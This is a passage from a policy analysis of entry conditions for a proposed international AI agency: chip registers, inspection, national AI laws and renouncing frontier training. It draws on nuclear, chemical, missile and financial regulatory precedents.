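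A state that accepts the protocol must report on its wider nuclear industry, including uranium mines, relevant research, and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples, which may reveal traces of undeclared material. In return, a state with a good record may receive fewer routine inspections. *NPT Briefing Book 2019 Section Three* (2020) describes this arrangement, known as integrated safeguards, as built around frequent reviews of each country's profile.

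The protocol is voluntary largely because it came after the NPT of 1968. The treaty requires a safeguards agreement, and diplomats could not simply add a second one later to the obligations of states that had already joined. Some governments also object to accepting more inspection while the nuclear powers keep their weapons. At the NPT review conference in 2026, the first draft described the two agreements together as the "enhanced verification standard". Negotiators dropped that line, according to *International Safeguards at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), and the final drafts called the protocol a "voluntary, sovereign decision". The conference ended without an agreed outcome, mainly because of a dispute over mentioning Iran.

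Most states have nevertheless signed up. At the end of June 2025, 191 states had a safeguards agreement in force and 144 had an Additional Protocol, including 138 with comprehensive agreements, according to the IAEA. A year later, 140 states had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, according to the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna's *IAEA6月理事会* (2026), a statement to the agency's board. Assurance takes time even for states with both. For 2025, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 such states, but it was still evaluating 63 others, according to the EEAS statement.

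A supplier can insist on the protocol even though the treaty does not require it, but it may prefer to make the sale. The United States plans a nuclear cooperation deal with Saudi Arabia that leaves the protocol out. Inspectors would have access only to declared sites, at two hours' notice if they were already on a site and 24 hours' notice otherwise. The IAEA's head told reporters in November 2026 that this was "very satisfactory", The Jerusalem Post reported.

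The founders of an AI agency can avoid this problem by including access to undeclared sites in the original treaty, though this would make the treaty harder to accept. If they leave such access for later, each member will be free to refuse it, and those that refuse may be the ones that inspectors most need to visit.

### A register of chips

The most detailed AI counterpart is Article V of *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It), which MIRI drafted for all states to join. It applies to any cluster of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

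Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each party would have to find all its covered clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers where available, and connections to one another. The party would update it at least every 90 days. The agency would monitor the facilities and could ask a party to merge them if there were too many to watch. Parties would give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. A broken chip would count as working until the agency certified its destruction.

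The limit of 16 follows from the draft's ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. One H100 performs at most 990 trillion operations a second, so 16 would need about two years to perform 10²⁴. A real training run would take longer because it uses only part of a chip's top speed. MIRI reasons that breaking the ban with a cluster too small for the register would be impractically slow.

Suppose a state has three groups of H100s in different cities, with no fast connection between them:

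| Site | H100s | Above the limit? | Shortest time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| University laboratory | 64 | Yes | 6 months |
| Hospital network | 16 | No | 2 years |
| Start-up company | 8 | No | 4 years |

Only the university's cluster exceeds the limit, so the register would show 64 of the state's 88 chips. The status of the hospital's 16 chips is slightly uncertain, because the draft defines a covered cluster as one "greater than 16" but exempts only those with "less than 16". If the hospital and the start-up linked their chips to work on one task, they would have a covered cluster of 24. The university could not avoid registration by splitting its chips into four groups of 16, because the draft forbids breaking up a cluster for that purpose.

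Someone could use an unregistered cluster to break some of the draft's other rules much sooner. Parties must report any training run above 10²² FLOP in advance, and the hospital's 16 chips could do that much in about a week. The draft also bans further training of an existing model beyond 10²³ FLOP, which those chips could reach in 73 days. So the register would help enforce the main ban much better than these lower limits. To enforce the lower limits, the agency would have to register much smaller clusters or find another way to learn about the training.

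### What a chip count can and cannot show

Chips are in some ways easier to account for than nuclear material. A plant that processes uranium always loses a little in its pipes and filters, and measurements of the rest have a margin of error. Chips can be counted individually and often have serial numbers. If a data centre started with 10,000 chips, received 2,000 and shipped 500, its accounts should show exactly 11,500. Inspectors can also compare these accounts with the sales records of the few companies that make advanced chips.

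Chips that a state bought before the treaty are harder to find than those it buys afterwards. To find them, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes combining mandatory reporting and supply records with electricity monitoring, intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and inspections on demand. Large data centres are hard to hide, but small ones could blend in with ordinary offices.

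A government could evade monitoring by splitting its chips among small sites. Fifty sites with 16 H100s each would cost about $25 million at 2025 prices. Together they could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 15 days at full speed, or in about five months if slow connections cut their efficiency to a tenth. This would violate the *If Anyone Builds It* draft, which treats chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are. But an inspector who visited any one site would find no more chips than the owner could legally keep unmonitored. The agency would need to trace chip sales and visit undeclared buildings to uncover the network.

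Article V makes each party responsible only for the clusters within its own jurisdiction, so it would not close the gap that the UN Scientific Advisory Board sees in rented data-centre capacity. A state's compute declaration should also cover large amounts of computing that its companies buy abroad, and those companies would have to report it.

Inspectors also learn little about how chips are being used from knowing where they are. The same chips can train a new model or run an existing one, and the owner can switch between the two by loading different software. The IAEA classes a state's possible route to bomb material as "near term" if it would take two years or less, but a data centre could switch from serving customers to a forbidden training run within a day. Annual inspections would be nearly useless against such a switch.

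MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips until engineers develop tamper-resistant mechanisms that can report on a chip's use. Inspectors would first determine whether chips were training models or running them. This has become harder because developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt many problems and reinforcing its successful attempts. While the model produces those attempts, the chips do the same work as when they serve customers.

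A state's past computing would be even harder to reconstruct. An AI agency could ask for a data centre's logs and electricity bills, much as the IAEA asked for South Africa's plant records, but an operator can delete or forge logs, and a bill shows only roughly how hard the chips worked. The agency would have nothing as informative as the americium in North Korea's samples. It might also be impossible to count the models a state trained before joining, because they are files that somebody can copy onto a portable drive. A first declaration of chips could establish what a state can do from then on, but it would be weak evidence of what the state had already made.

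### What a declaration exposes

Inspectors with this much access would see information that companies and armies want to keep secret. A cluster's design may be a trade secret, and its customers may include banks or defence ministries. Article V makes no exception for military clusters. For any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the *If Anyone Builds It* draft would also require the state to hand over all the training code and give agency staff supervised access to the data. The draft provides for access logs and protection against copying, but MIRI's paper still lists leaks of sensitive information as a risk of its proposal.

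A register also shows other governments which sites to attack. Iran agreed in its 2015 nuclear deal to keep its working enrichment centrifuges at two sites, Natanz and Fordow, and Israel and the United States struck both in June 2025. The notes to Article V of MIRI's draft treaty cite this as evidence that concentrating equipment makes a violator easier to stop. A candidate that distrusted the other members would worry that it also made the candidate easier to attack, and might want a promise that nobody would attack declared facilities. MIRI's draft could not easily include one, because it relies on the possibility of destroying the chips of a party that persists in violating the treaty.

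These fears would be strongest in the states with the most computing power to declare. The IAEA concentrates its inspections on countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their facilities to offer for inspection. Under the same arrangement, an AI agency would inspect university clusters in small countries but not the largest data centres, which are in the United States and China. To inspect those data centres, it would need more access from its most powerful members than the IAEA has ever obtained from the nuclear powers.

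### Before entry or by a deadline?

North Korea is the best argument for inspecting a state before admitting it. For its first six years in the NPT, North Korea had to do little as a member, and it used the time to run a reactor. If the NPT had required a verified inventory first, North Korea would have had to admit inspectors to Yongbyon before it could become a party, as its Soviet supplier wanted.

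But North Korea might then have stayed outside and run the same reactor without breaking any promise. Because it had joined, the IAEA could demand an inventory and later report the country to the UN Security Council for breaking its agreement. In South Africa, IAEA inspectors needed about two years for a full check, even with good records and a helpful government. If the NPT had required that check before entry, a state with enough highly enriched uranium for several bombs would have spent those two years outside the treaty.

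A long wait would affect chip counts even more, because companies buy and move chips all the time. An inventory inspectors verified at the start of a two-year application would be badly out of date by the end. Even established inspections quickly lose their value when interrupted. Since June 2025, inspectors have had no access to the Iranian sites damaged that month, and the IAEA (2026) can no longer account for 440 kg of highly enriched uranium it had previously verified.

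A short deadline after entry is therefore better, provided that missing it carries a penalty. The NPT's eighteen-month deadline carried no automatic penalty. The Nuclear Suppliers Group partly made up for this in 1992, when it agreed to make comprehensive safeguards a general condition of major nuclear sales to states without nuclear weapons. An AI agency could adopt a similar rule from the start. A new member would take on all its duties at once, but it could not vote or buy advanced chips from other members until it had filed its register and inspectors had checked the main sites.

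MIRI's 120 days seems a reasonable period for the filing, but it should start when the treaty takes effect for the joining state, as the filing period does under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under Article V, the 120 days start when the treaty itself enters into force, so a state that joined three years later would already have missed the deadline. Checking the filing would take longer, and the agency could allow chip sales in stages as it verified more sites.

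Withholding chips would put pressure on a country that has to import them, but it would have much less effect on the United States, whose companies design most of them, or on China, which makes some of its own. Neither would likely open its data centres while the other's stayed closed, so they would probably have to exchange registers on the same day and admit inspectors at the same time.

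## Which national laws and safety standards would a candidate need?

An AI treaty would generally bind only the states that joined it, so each member would need national law to bind the companies that own much of the hardware. If Norway joined a treaty that required notice of large training runs, a company in Oslo that kept a run secret would usually not be breaking the law until the Norwegian parliament passed a law requiring notice. Courts in some countries apply treaties directly, but even there a prosecutor generally needs a statute that defines the offence and sets the penalty.

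Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to forbid people and companies on its territory to do what the convention forbids the party itself to do, and to make violations a crime. Such laws are called national implementing legislation. An AI agency would need its members to pass similar laws, and would have to decide how much of this legislation a candidate must pass before joining.

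### What the law would contain

In 2013 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed on seven measures that every member's law should include, even if the country has no chemical weapons and no plants to declare. OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) lists them: definitions, controls on dangerous chemicals and their trade, prohibitions, penalties, jurisdiction over offences committed abroad, a legal basis for detailed regulations, and a national authority.

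An AI law could copy most of this list. It would define which chips and training runs it covers, and give a regulator the power to enter data centres, demand records and stop a run. Companies would have to report serious incidents and large chip purchases. Jurisdiction over conduct abroad would matter more than it does for chemicals, because the law would have to apply to training runs on computers rented abroad.

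The law could require a company to get a license before starting a large training run, or only to notify the regulator and go ahead unless the regulator objects. Licensing gives the government more control, but it requires staff who can judge a proposed model before it exists, and few governments employ such people.

A member would also need export controls on AI chips, or a company there could buy them legally and resell them to a state outside the agreement. Finally, the law would have to protect trade secrets a regulator sees, probably with criminal penalties for officials who leak them.

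Penalties deter a company only if breaking the rules is likely to cost more than it earns:

expected penalty = chance of being caught × fine

Suppose a developer could make an extra $50 million by skipping required tests and releasing a model early. A fine of $1 million, the most that California's frontier AI law allows per violation, would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught. The European Union can fine a large developer 3% of its worldwide turnover, which is $600 million for a company with $20 billion in sales. With a one-in-ten chance of paying that fine, the expected penalty is $60 million, so complying would be slightly cheaper.

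### Before entry or afterwards?

VERTIC, a London non-profit that works on treaty verification, explains in its guide *National Implementation Measures* that the duty to pass such a law, like the Chemical Weapons Convention's other duties, does not begin until a state is bound by the convention. Article VII sets no deadline for passing the law.

Progress has been slow. The convention took effect in 1997, but at the end of July 2025 only 130 of its 193 parties had laws covering all seven measures. Another 36 had laws covering some of them, and 27 had either passed none or not reported any to the OPCW. Four years earlier, OPCW (2021) counted 118 parties with complete laws, so the number has grown by three a year. At this pace, the remaining 63 parties would not finish until about 2046.

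Even these figures depend on governments' own reports. Only nine of the 27 answered the OPCW's 2025 request for information. Some other governments reported less legislation than they had in earlier years, which the OPCW attributes partly to poor record-keeping. Yet 192 of the 193 parties have named a national authority. Naming an office is evidently much easier than passing a criminal statute, so an AI agency would learn little by asking a candidate only whether it has an AI regulator.

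Slow legislation would probably do more harm in AI than in chemical weapons control. A country without a chemical weapons law can still prosecute a poisoner for murder, but ordinary criminal law does not cover training a model that is too large.

A government that wants to join the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, another Council of Europe treaty, starts with its own law. According to the Council of Europe's *The Convention on Cybercrime (Budapest Convention, ETS No. 185) and its Protocols*, it should have a law, or at least a draft, showing that it has implemented the convention or is likely to. It then asks for an invitation, which requires the existing parties' agreement, as under the Council of Europe's AI convention. The Budapest Convention has 84 parties, and 13 more states have signed it or been invited to join. China, Russia and India are in neither group.

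Accepting a draft law is a sensible compromise. A government does not have to work to pass a statute before it knows whether the other parties want the state to join, and those parties can see what the government intends. A parliament can still weaken or reject the draft, so an AI agency could invite a state based on a draft but admit the state only once the law is in force.

The Budapest Convention has also influenced states that never joined. By December 2025, 164 states had used it as a guide or source for their own laws, according to the Council of Europe's *Benefits of acceding*. This measure is loose, since a state that borrowed one definition could count, but it suggests that a treaty clear enough to copy can spread rules to states that reject membership or cannot get it.

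Four groups of exporting governments expect even more, because they look for controls that already work. Their published criteria include:

- for nuclear goods, having in force "a legally-based domestic export control system" (Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Participants*)
- for materials and equipment useful for chemical and biological weapons, "an effective export control system" with licensing, enforcement and penalties (Australia Group's *Membership*)
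- for conventional arms and related technology, "fully effective export controls" (Wassenaar Arrangement)
- for missile technology, a "legally based effective export control system" that the government also "administers and enforces" effectively (MTCR's *Membership*, from the Missile Technology Control Regime)

The Australia Group asks a candidate for detailed information on its export laws and policy, and makes no exceptions to its criteria. The Missile Technology Control Regime sends officials from four member governments to the candidate's capital. None of the four criteria defines "effective", so a candidate cannot know in advance how many inspectors or prosecutions would be enough.

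These groups can be demanding partly because they need only states that make, export or tranship the goods as members. An AI agency might apply the same test to the few economies that produce advanced chips. But any country that has imported 10,000 chips could resell them, so importers would also need a working system for controlling re-exports.

### Law on paper and law in use

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, now checks laws and their effects separately. *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance* explains that FATF gives each country two sets of scores. The technical compliance scores show whether the country has the laws and powers that FATF's 40 recommendations require, and the effectiveness scores show how far it achieves 11 practical outcomes, such as proper supervision of banks.

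A country can have adequate laws without applying them effectively. FATF (2022) found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012, but only 10% supervised businesses effectively. While 52% had adequate laws to reveal who really owns a company, only 9% were substantially effective at applying them. The report criticises the many countries that take a "tick box" approach, passing laws without attending to results.

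Part of the gap comes from how the FATF collected the data. It raised a country's legal score when the country fixed its laws, but the effectiveness score dated from the last full evaluation, which might have been several years earlier. Some countries had probably become more effective since then, but this seems unlikely to explain most of the difference between 52% and 9%.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, also checks how states implement their laws. Trager and colleagues write that its audits cover five regulatory areas, including legislation, and three areas of implementation, including licensing and the resolution of safety problems. Auditors can declare a "Significant Safety Concern" if a state may be unable to oversee its airlines or airports properly. ICAO does not ground aircraft itself, but the United States runs its own checks against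 ICAO standards and can bar a failing country's airlines from operating in the US.

Audits like these would be hard to turn into an entry test for AI. Auditors judge effectiveness from a record of inspections, cases and penalties, and a regulator that opened six months ago has almost none. A candidate could show them its statute, staff and budget, but they would have to predict from these whether the regulator will be effective. The FATF makes a similar forecast about its own candidates. According to its membership procedure, it uses a high-level visit to consider whether the country could pass a full evaluation and reach satisfactory technical compliance.

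The main test of whether a state's laws and safety standards work would therefore come after it joins, and would have to come soon. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has shortened its evaluation cycle from about ten years to six, but AI developers could release many generations of models in six years.

### What the AI proposals would require

Trager and colleagues bring both kinds of assessment into their certification scheme. Their organisation would examine whether a state had adopted the international standards in law and whether it could reliably enforce them, probably by checking for a defined set of outcomes as the FATF does. They sketch three licences that a state's law could require:

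| Who or what needs a licence | Example threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model | More than 10²⁴ FLOP of training | Describe the data, hardware and training plan in advance; evaluate the risks |
| An AI company | Training above a set amount of compute | Show that its systems are secure and that it has followed earlier rules |
| A data centre and its operator | More than 1,000 data-centre chips | Refuse unlicensed customers, account for chips, report frontier training |

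Licensing data centres as well as developers gives the regulator a second source of information, since an operator can report a customer that tries to train in secret. The example thresholds leave a gap, however. A data centre with 900 H100s would need no licence, but at full speed it could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 13 days. A developer that secretly trained there would be breaking the law, but the operator, perhaps the only outsider who knew, would have no duty to report it. A lower chip threshold would close the gap, but the regulator would have to license many more small operators.

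A small country might struggle to hire people who can check whether companies meet its safety standards. The proposed organisation could monitor companies on the country's behalf, while the country kept responsibility for punishing violations. This would let a country with a sound law but few experts meet the enforcement requirement for membership.

MIRI's draft treaty restricts research as well as computing. Article IX requires each party to create or empower a domestic agency that keeps in touch with researchers working close to the forbidden topics and makes sure they know the rules. The party must change its laws so that the agency can impose penalties that are proportionate to the violation but severe enough to deter. The agency must also provide a secure way for researchers to report forbidden results they discover by accident.

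The number of people at the very top of the field may be small. The notes to the draft cite a 2025 interview in which David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget to develop a frontier model. But the agency would also have to know researchers in neighbouring fields, and there are far more of them.

Parties would have to assist with international checks, which could include interviewing former researchers, tracking their jobs and whereabouts, and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations. Many democracies would find it difficult to write these duties into law. Germany's constitution, for example, protects freedom of research. A candidate might need to amend its constitution or persuade its courts that the danger justified the restriction. Other members could not be sure of the outcome when they admitted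 the candidate.

### How today's laws would fare

Few existing government AI policies would meet a requirement for binding rules on frontier safety. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) cites an OECD count of more than 1,300 AI policies worldwide, the vast majority non-binding.

The European Union comes closest to having the laws a candidate would need. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed that threshold, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting their sale and imposing fines.

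However, the EU AI Act does not cover military AI, or research and development before a model goes on the market, so a model that a company built purely for its own use could fall outside its rules. The Commission also enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so Germany or France would have to rely on an EU institution to meet a condition placed on them as states. An AI agency would need to accept that arrangement or admit the EU itself.

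South Korea would pass on paper because its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. But a company that ignores a corrective order faces a fine of at most 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The threshold is also ten times the EU's, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would face safety duties there but not under this part of the Korean law.

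Japan's 2025 AI law would not qualify because it contains no penalties. It promotes AI, asks companies to cooperate with the government, and allows officials to investigate problems and give advice.

China already has a system for reviewing AI services before release, which most countries lack. Under its 2023 rules on generative AI, many companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer a service to the public, so officials can stop a release. But the assessments deal mainly with political and other harmful content, and the rules exempt models that a company does not offer to the public. To join, China would have to add tests for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and apply them to models that companies use only internally.

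The United States has almost the opposite problem. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) reports that developers voluntarily submit models for federal testing to a centre with a budget of $15 million. Yet in June 2026 the government used an export control directive to effectively suspend worldwide access to Anthropic's model Fable 5, after another company found a way around the model's safeguards. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. An assessor using the FATF's two scores would find that the government can act against a dangerous model but has no statute requiring developers to have their models checked.

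Congress was considering a stronger bill, the FRONTIER Act, in August. It would require private auditors who found an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could then suspend the model. Sexton objects that the bill would not require anyone to decide, before a model is released, whether to block it.

American states have gone further than the federal government. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, and New York has passed a similar law. But the US Constitution does not allow these states to make treaties, and the United States could not use two state laws to show that the whole country met the condition.

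| Jurisdiction | Main rules | Trigger for frontier duties | Strongest sanction | Would it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Withdrawal from the market; fines up to 3% of turnover | Mostly |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Corrective orders; fines of about $20,000 | On paper |
| China | 2023 generative AI rules | Offering a service to the public | Blocking the service | Only with new safety tests |
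| Japan | 2025 AI law | None | Official advice | No |
| United States, federal | Voluntary testing | None | Export control directives | No |
| California | 2025 frontier AI law | 10²⁶ FLOP | Fines up to $1 million per violation | Cannot join |

An agency that required a binding frontier law before entry would exclude the United States, home to most of the leading developers, until Congress passed one. The Budapest Convention's approach would be less strict, because a serious bill could be enough for an invitation. The United States would easily pass a test of chip export controls, because it has an established licensing system for advanced chips.

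### Is there a standard to meet?

If a law requires developers to make their models "safe", someone has to define the tests and the pass mark. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy argue in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models. Models soon score too highly for tests to distinguish between them, published results often omit their uncertainty, and a certificate can go out of date when the developer changes the model. The industry also has no agreed standards for deciding whether to release a model after a worrying result.

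AI regulators have no safety standards as well tested as those in aviation, where regulators can check whether a country's engineers inspect an aircraft part at the required interval. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems, but a company can follow it and still build a dangerous model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI deals with severe risks more directly, though it lets developers set many of their own limits.

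Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying a developer's testing process and its continuous monitoring, and treating early evaluations as provisional. An AI agency could take the same approach with states by requiring a candidate's law to guarantee outside evaluators access to models before release, including models that companies use only internally, and to give the regulator power to delay a release. Lawyers can check whether a state meets those conditions, without waiting for scientists to agree on how much risk is too much.

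The detailed standards would change after the state joined, perhaps several times a year. A parliament cannot pass a new statute each time, so the candidate's law would have to let the regulator adopt new tests and thresholds by regulation. The Chemical Weapons Convention's list of seven measures includes such a power, but the OPCW is still helping governments update their laws to match changes to the convention's list of controlled chemicals.

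## Should a state have to give up frontier AI development to join?

A state can declare its chips, pass a strict licensing law and still develop frontier AI. Some proposals would also require it to renounce some frontier development that it could otherwise legally pursue.

Governments have made several kinds of promises to give up or limit a technology. They can promise never to build a whole class of system, as parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have done. They can accept a limit that binds every party, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1974 by agreeing to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Existing members can also impose a limit on newcomers while keeping what they themselves have already built.

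Banning a class of AI system requires a definition that inspectors can apply. Miotti's draft treaty for a global compute cap would also ban artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI with human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks. Governments could argue for years about whether today's models already meet that definition. MIRI defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and nobody could safely test whether a system meets that definition. Both proposals therefore also limit training compute. Under MIRI's drafts, anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

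### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise never to make or acquire them. Article IV recognises every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits those with the technology to help the others. Under Article VI, all parties promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament and an end to the nuclear arms race.

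The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty counts a state as a nuclear power only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so, and no other state can now qualify. India, which first tested in 1974, has never joined and objects that the treaty divides the world into two classes of state. Many members also complain that they had to give up nuclear weapons as soon as they joined, while Article VI sets no deadline for the five nuclear powers to disarm. All five still have nuclear weapons.

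The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, so in 1995 the members without nuclear weapons could have insisted on a short renewal and asked for more disarmament before the next one. Instead, the parties made the treaty permanent, which left those members with less leverage over disarmament.

Almost every state has accepted the nuclear non-proliferation bargain, partly because its neighbours did too. Brazil has less reason to want a bomb if Argentina cannot have one. Rivals with similar AI industries could likewise benefit from each other's restraint. But a country with no AI developers gains little when a neighbour that also has none promises restraint, so it would expect the leading states to offer something in return for joining.

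### Giving up missiles to join

The Missile Technology Control Regime is the closest precedent for requiring states to give up a capability as a condition of joining. The United States and six allies founded it in 1987 to coordinate their missile exports. Its strictest controls cover missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Those thresholds roughly match the weight of a crude nuclear warhead and the distances across a compact region such as the Middle East.

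The Missile Technology Control Regime's guidelines restrict what members export, but not what they build for themselves. In September 1993, the United States decided to support new members only if they gave up offensive missiles above the regime's threshold, though it exempted the five recognised nuclear powers. The regime admits members by consensus, so the United States could veto any applicant that refused, as Diamond explains in *U.S., Ukraine Sign Nuclear Accord, Agree on MTCR Accession* (1998).

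In return, new members could keep civilian space rockets and became eligible to buy technology for them from other members. Bowen (1997), in *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, compares this to the NPT's exchange of military for civilian nuclear technology. The arrangement was weak because space rockets and ballistic missiles use virtually identical technology. Critics warned that the regime would become a "missile supermarket", where states joined to build larger rockets.

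Argentina had been developing the Condor II, a rocket with a planned range of 800 to 1,000 kilometres. It called the rocket a satellite launcher, but in 1988 American intelligence found that the aim was to supply Egypt and Iraq with 200 missiles each. Argentina cancelled the Condor II in 1990, largely because of the members' embargo and American pressure, and joined the regime in 1993. The new US policy came too late for Argentina to keep a space launcher.

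Brazil joined two years later on better terms. It abandoned its offensive missile programmes and passed an export control law, but kept its satellite launcher. The embargo had already almost stopped work on the launcher, and membership let Brazil buy the parts it needed. In both countries, years without foreign technology had made what the government gave up less valuable. An AI agency could offer a similar deal only if its members already controlled the chip supply and enforced that control.

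South Korea gained freedom to build longer-range missiles when it joined the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). In 1979 it had promised the United States not to build any with a range above 180 kilometres, in exchange for American technology. In 1995 it asked for a higher limit because North Korea's missiles were improving. The two governments agreed on 300 kilometres in January 2001, enough to reach Pyongyang, and the United States announced its support for South Korean membership the same day, according to Wagner's *S. Korea, U.S. Agree on Missile Guidelines, MTCR Membership* (2001). The United States accepted a limit of 800 kilometres in 2012, and the two governments dropped the restrictions in 2021.

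Ukraine, which had inherited Scud missiles from the Soviet Union, held out for the same softer terms as Russia, which had kept its long-range missiles when it joined in 1995. In March 1998 the United States agreed that Ukraine could keep its hundreds of Scuds until they wore out and did not have to rule out building new short-range missiles. On the same day Ukraine promised to end its nuclear trade with Iran, which cost a Ukrainian company a $45 million turbine order. Ukraine's president expected space launch contracts, worth $40 million or more each, to make up for the loss.

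Poland and the Czech Republic joined that same year, having destroyed their ballistic missiles partly to improve their chances, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*. Ukraine had refused to destroy its missiles and still got in, as did India in 2016 with a much larger missile programme. If an AI agency made similar exceptions, it would encourage later applicants to bargain harder, and members that had already given up frontier development might want to resume some of it.

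### Ukraine's nuclear weapons

Ukraine had already given up something much more dangerous, the nuclear arsenal left on its territory when the Soviet Union broke up. It was the world's third-largest, although Moscow controlled the launch codes. In January 1994, Ukraine agreed with the United States and Russia to hand over the weapons. The deal gave it seven years to do so once its parliament had ratified the NPT and an arms reduction treaty, according to Deseret News' *3-Way Pact Sets Stage for Ukraine Disarmament*. Russia would send back fuel for Ukrainian power stations in exchange for the uranium in the warheads.

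Parliament approved the NPT that November by 301 votes to 8, as The Moscow Times reported in *Ukraine Joins Nonproliferation Treaty*. The remaining dispute was over security. In December the United States, Russia and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum, promising to respect Ukraine's existing borders, not to use force against it, and to seek UN Security Council action if anyone threatened it with nuclear weapons. The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Signs Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* noted that these were largely the assurances any state receives on joining the NPT, and that they fell some way short of Ukraine's maximum demands. None of the three had to defend Ukraine, and Russia could veto any Security Council action.

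The last nuclear warheads left Ukraine in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. The United States and Britain responded with sanctions and weapons but did not send troops to fight.

Keeping the nuclear weapons on its territory might not have protected Ukraine. It could not launch them in 1994, and trying to take control of them would have been expensive and could have lost it Western support. But the terms were still poor, because Ukraine handed over all the weapons within two years in return for promises that had to hold for decades. When Russia broke those promises, Ukraine had nothing left to withhold. South Africa had also dismantled its nuclear weapons, but it had no neighbour comparable to Russia.

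A state that stops training AI models keeps its engineers and probably its chips, so it could start again more easily than Ukraine could have rebuilt a nuclear arsenal. But if a rival had secretly trained larger models for two years, the state would restart two years behind.

### MIRI's limits

MIRI's website draft, from *If Anyone Builds It*, and its stricter paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, share the same thresholds:

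| Training run | Website draft | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No restriction | No restriction |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance; the run may start if the agency does not reply or ask for more time within 30 days | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing, on site; only approved techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | Banned |

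Both versions allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

The thresholds fit the ceiling of 16 H100s on unmonitored clusters. With each chip at its full 990 teraFLOP per second:

16 × 990 × 10¹² = 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about 7 days

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or about 2 years

These times assume 16-bit arithmetic. MIRI gets the same result by assuming less precise 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, on chips that run at half their capacity.

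Many existing models exceed the limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. MIRI counted between 50 and 100 models above the limit in mid-2025. Leading developers rarely publish how much compute they use for training, but outsiders estimate that the largest models of 2025 took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit. The leading models of late 2026 almost certainly exceed it too.

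A fixed limit becomes less effective as training methods improve. Historically, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year:

compute needed after *t* years = compute needed today ÷ 3ᵗ

At that rate, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 with 10²⁴ FLOP after one year. A model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would fit under the limit in a little over four years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

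To hold AI capabilities steady, the agency would have to keep lowering its limits. The largest cluster allowed without monitoring would shrink from 16 chips to about five after one year, and to less than one chip after three. MIRI wants to avoid this by also banning research that makes training more efficient. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a compute limit without such a ban and expects AI to keep improving under it.

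A state cannot know when it joins how much it will have to give up, because the limits can change later. In both MIRI drafts, the head of the technical staff could lower a limit immediately for 30 days if waiting posed a security risk. Making the change permanent would require a majority of a 15-member council in the website draft, and the agreement of both the United States and China in the paper. A small country might accept the current limit but hesitate to let those two governments set later ones.

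### An option or a lead

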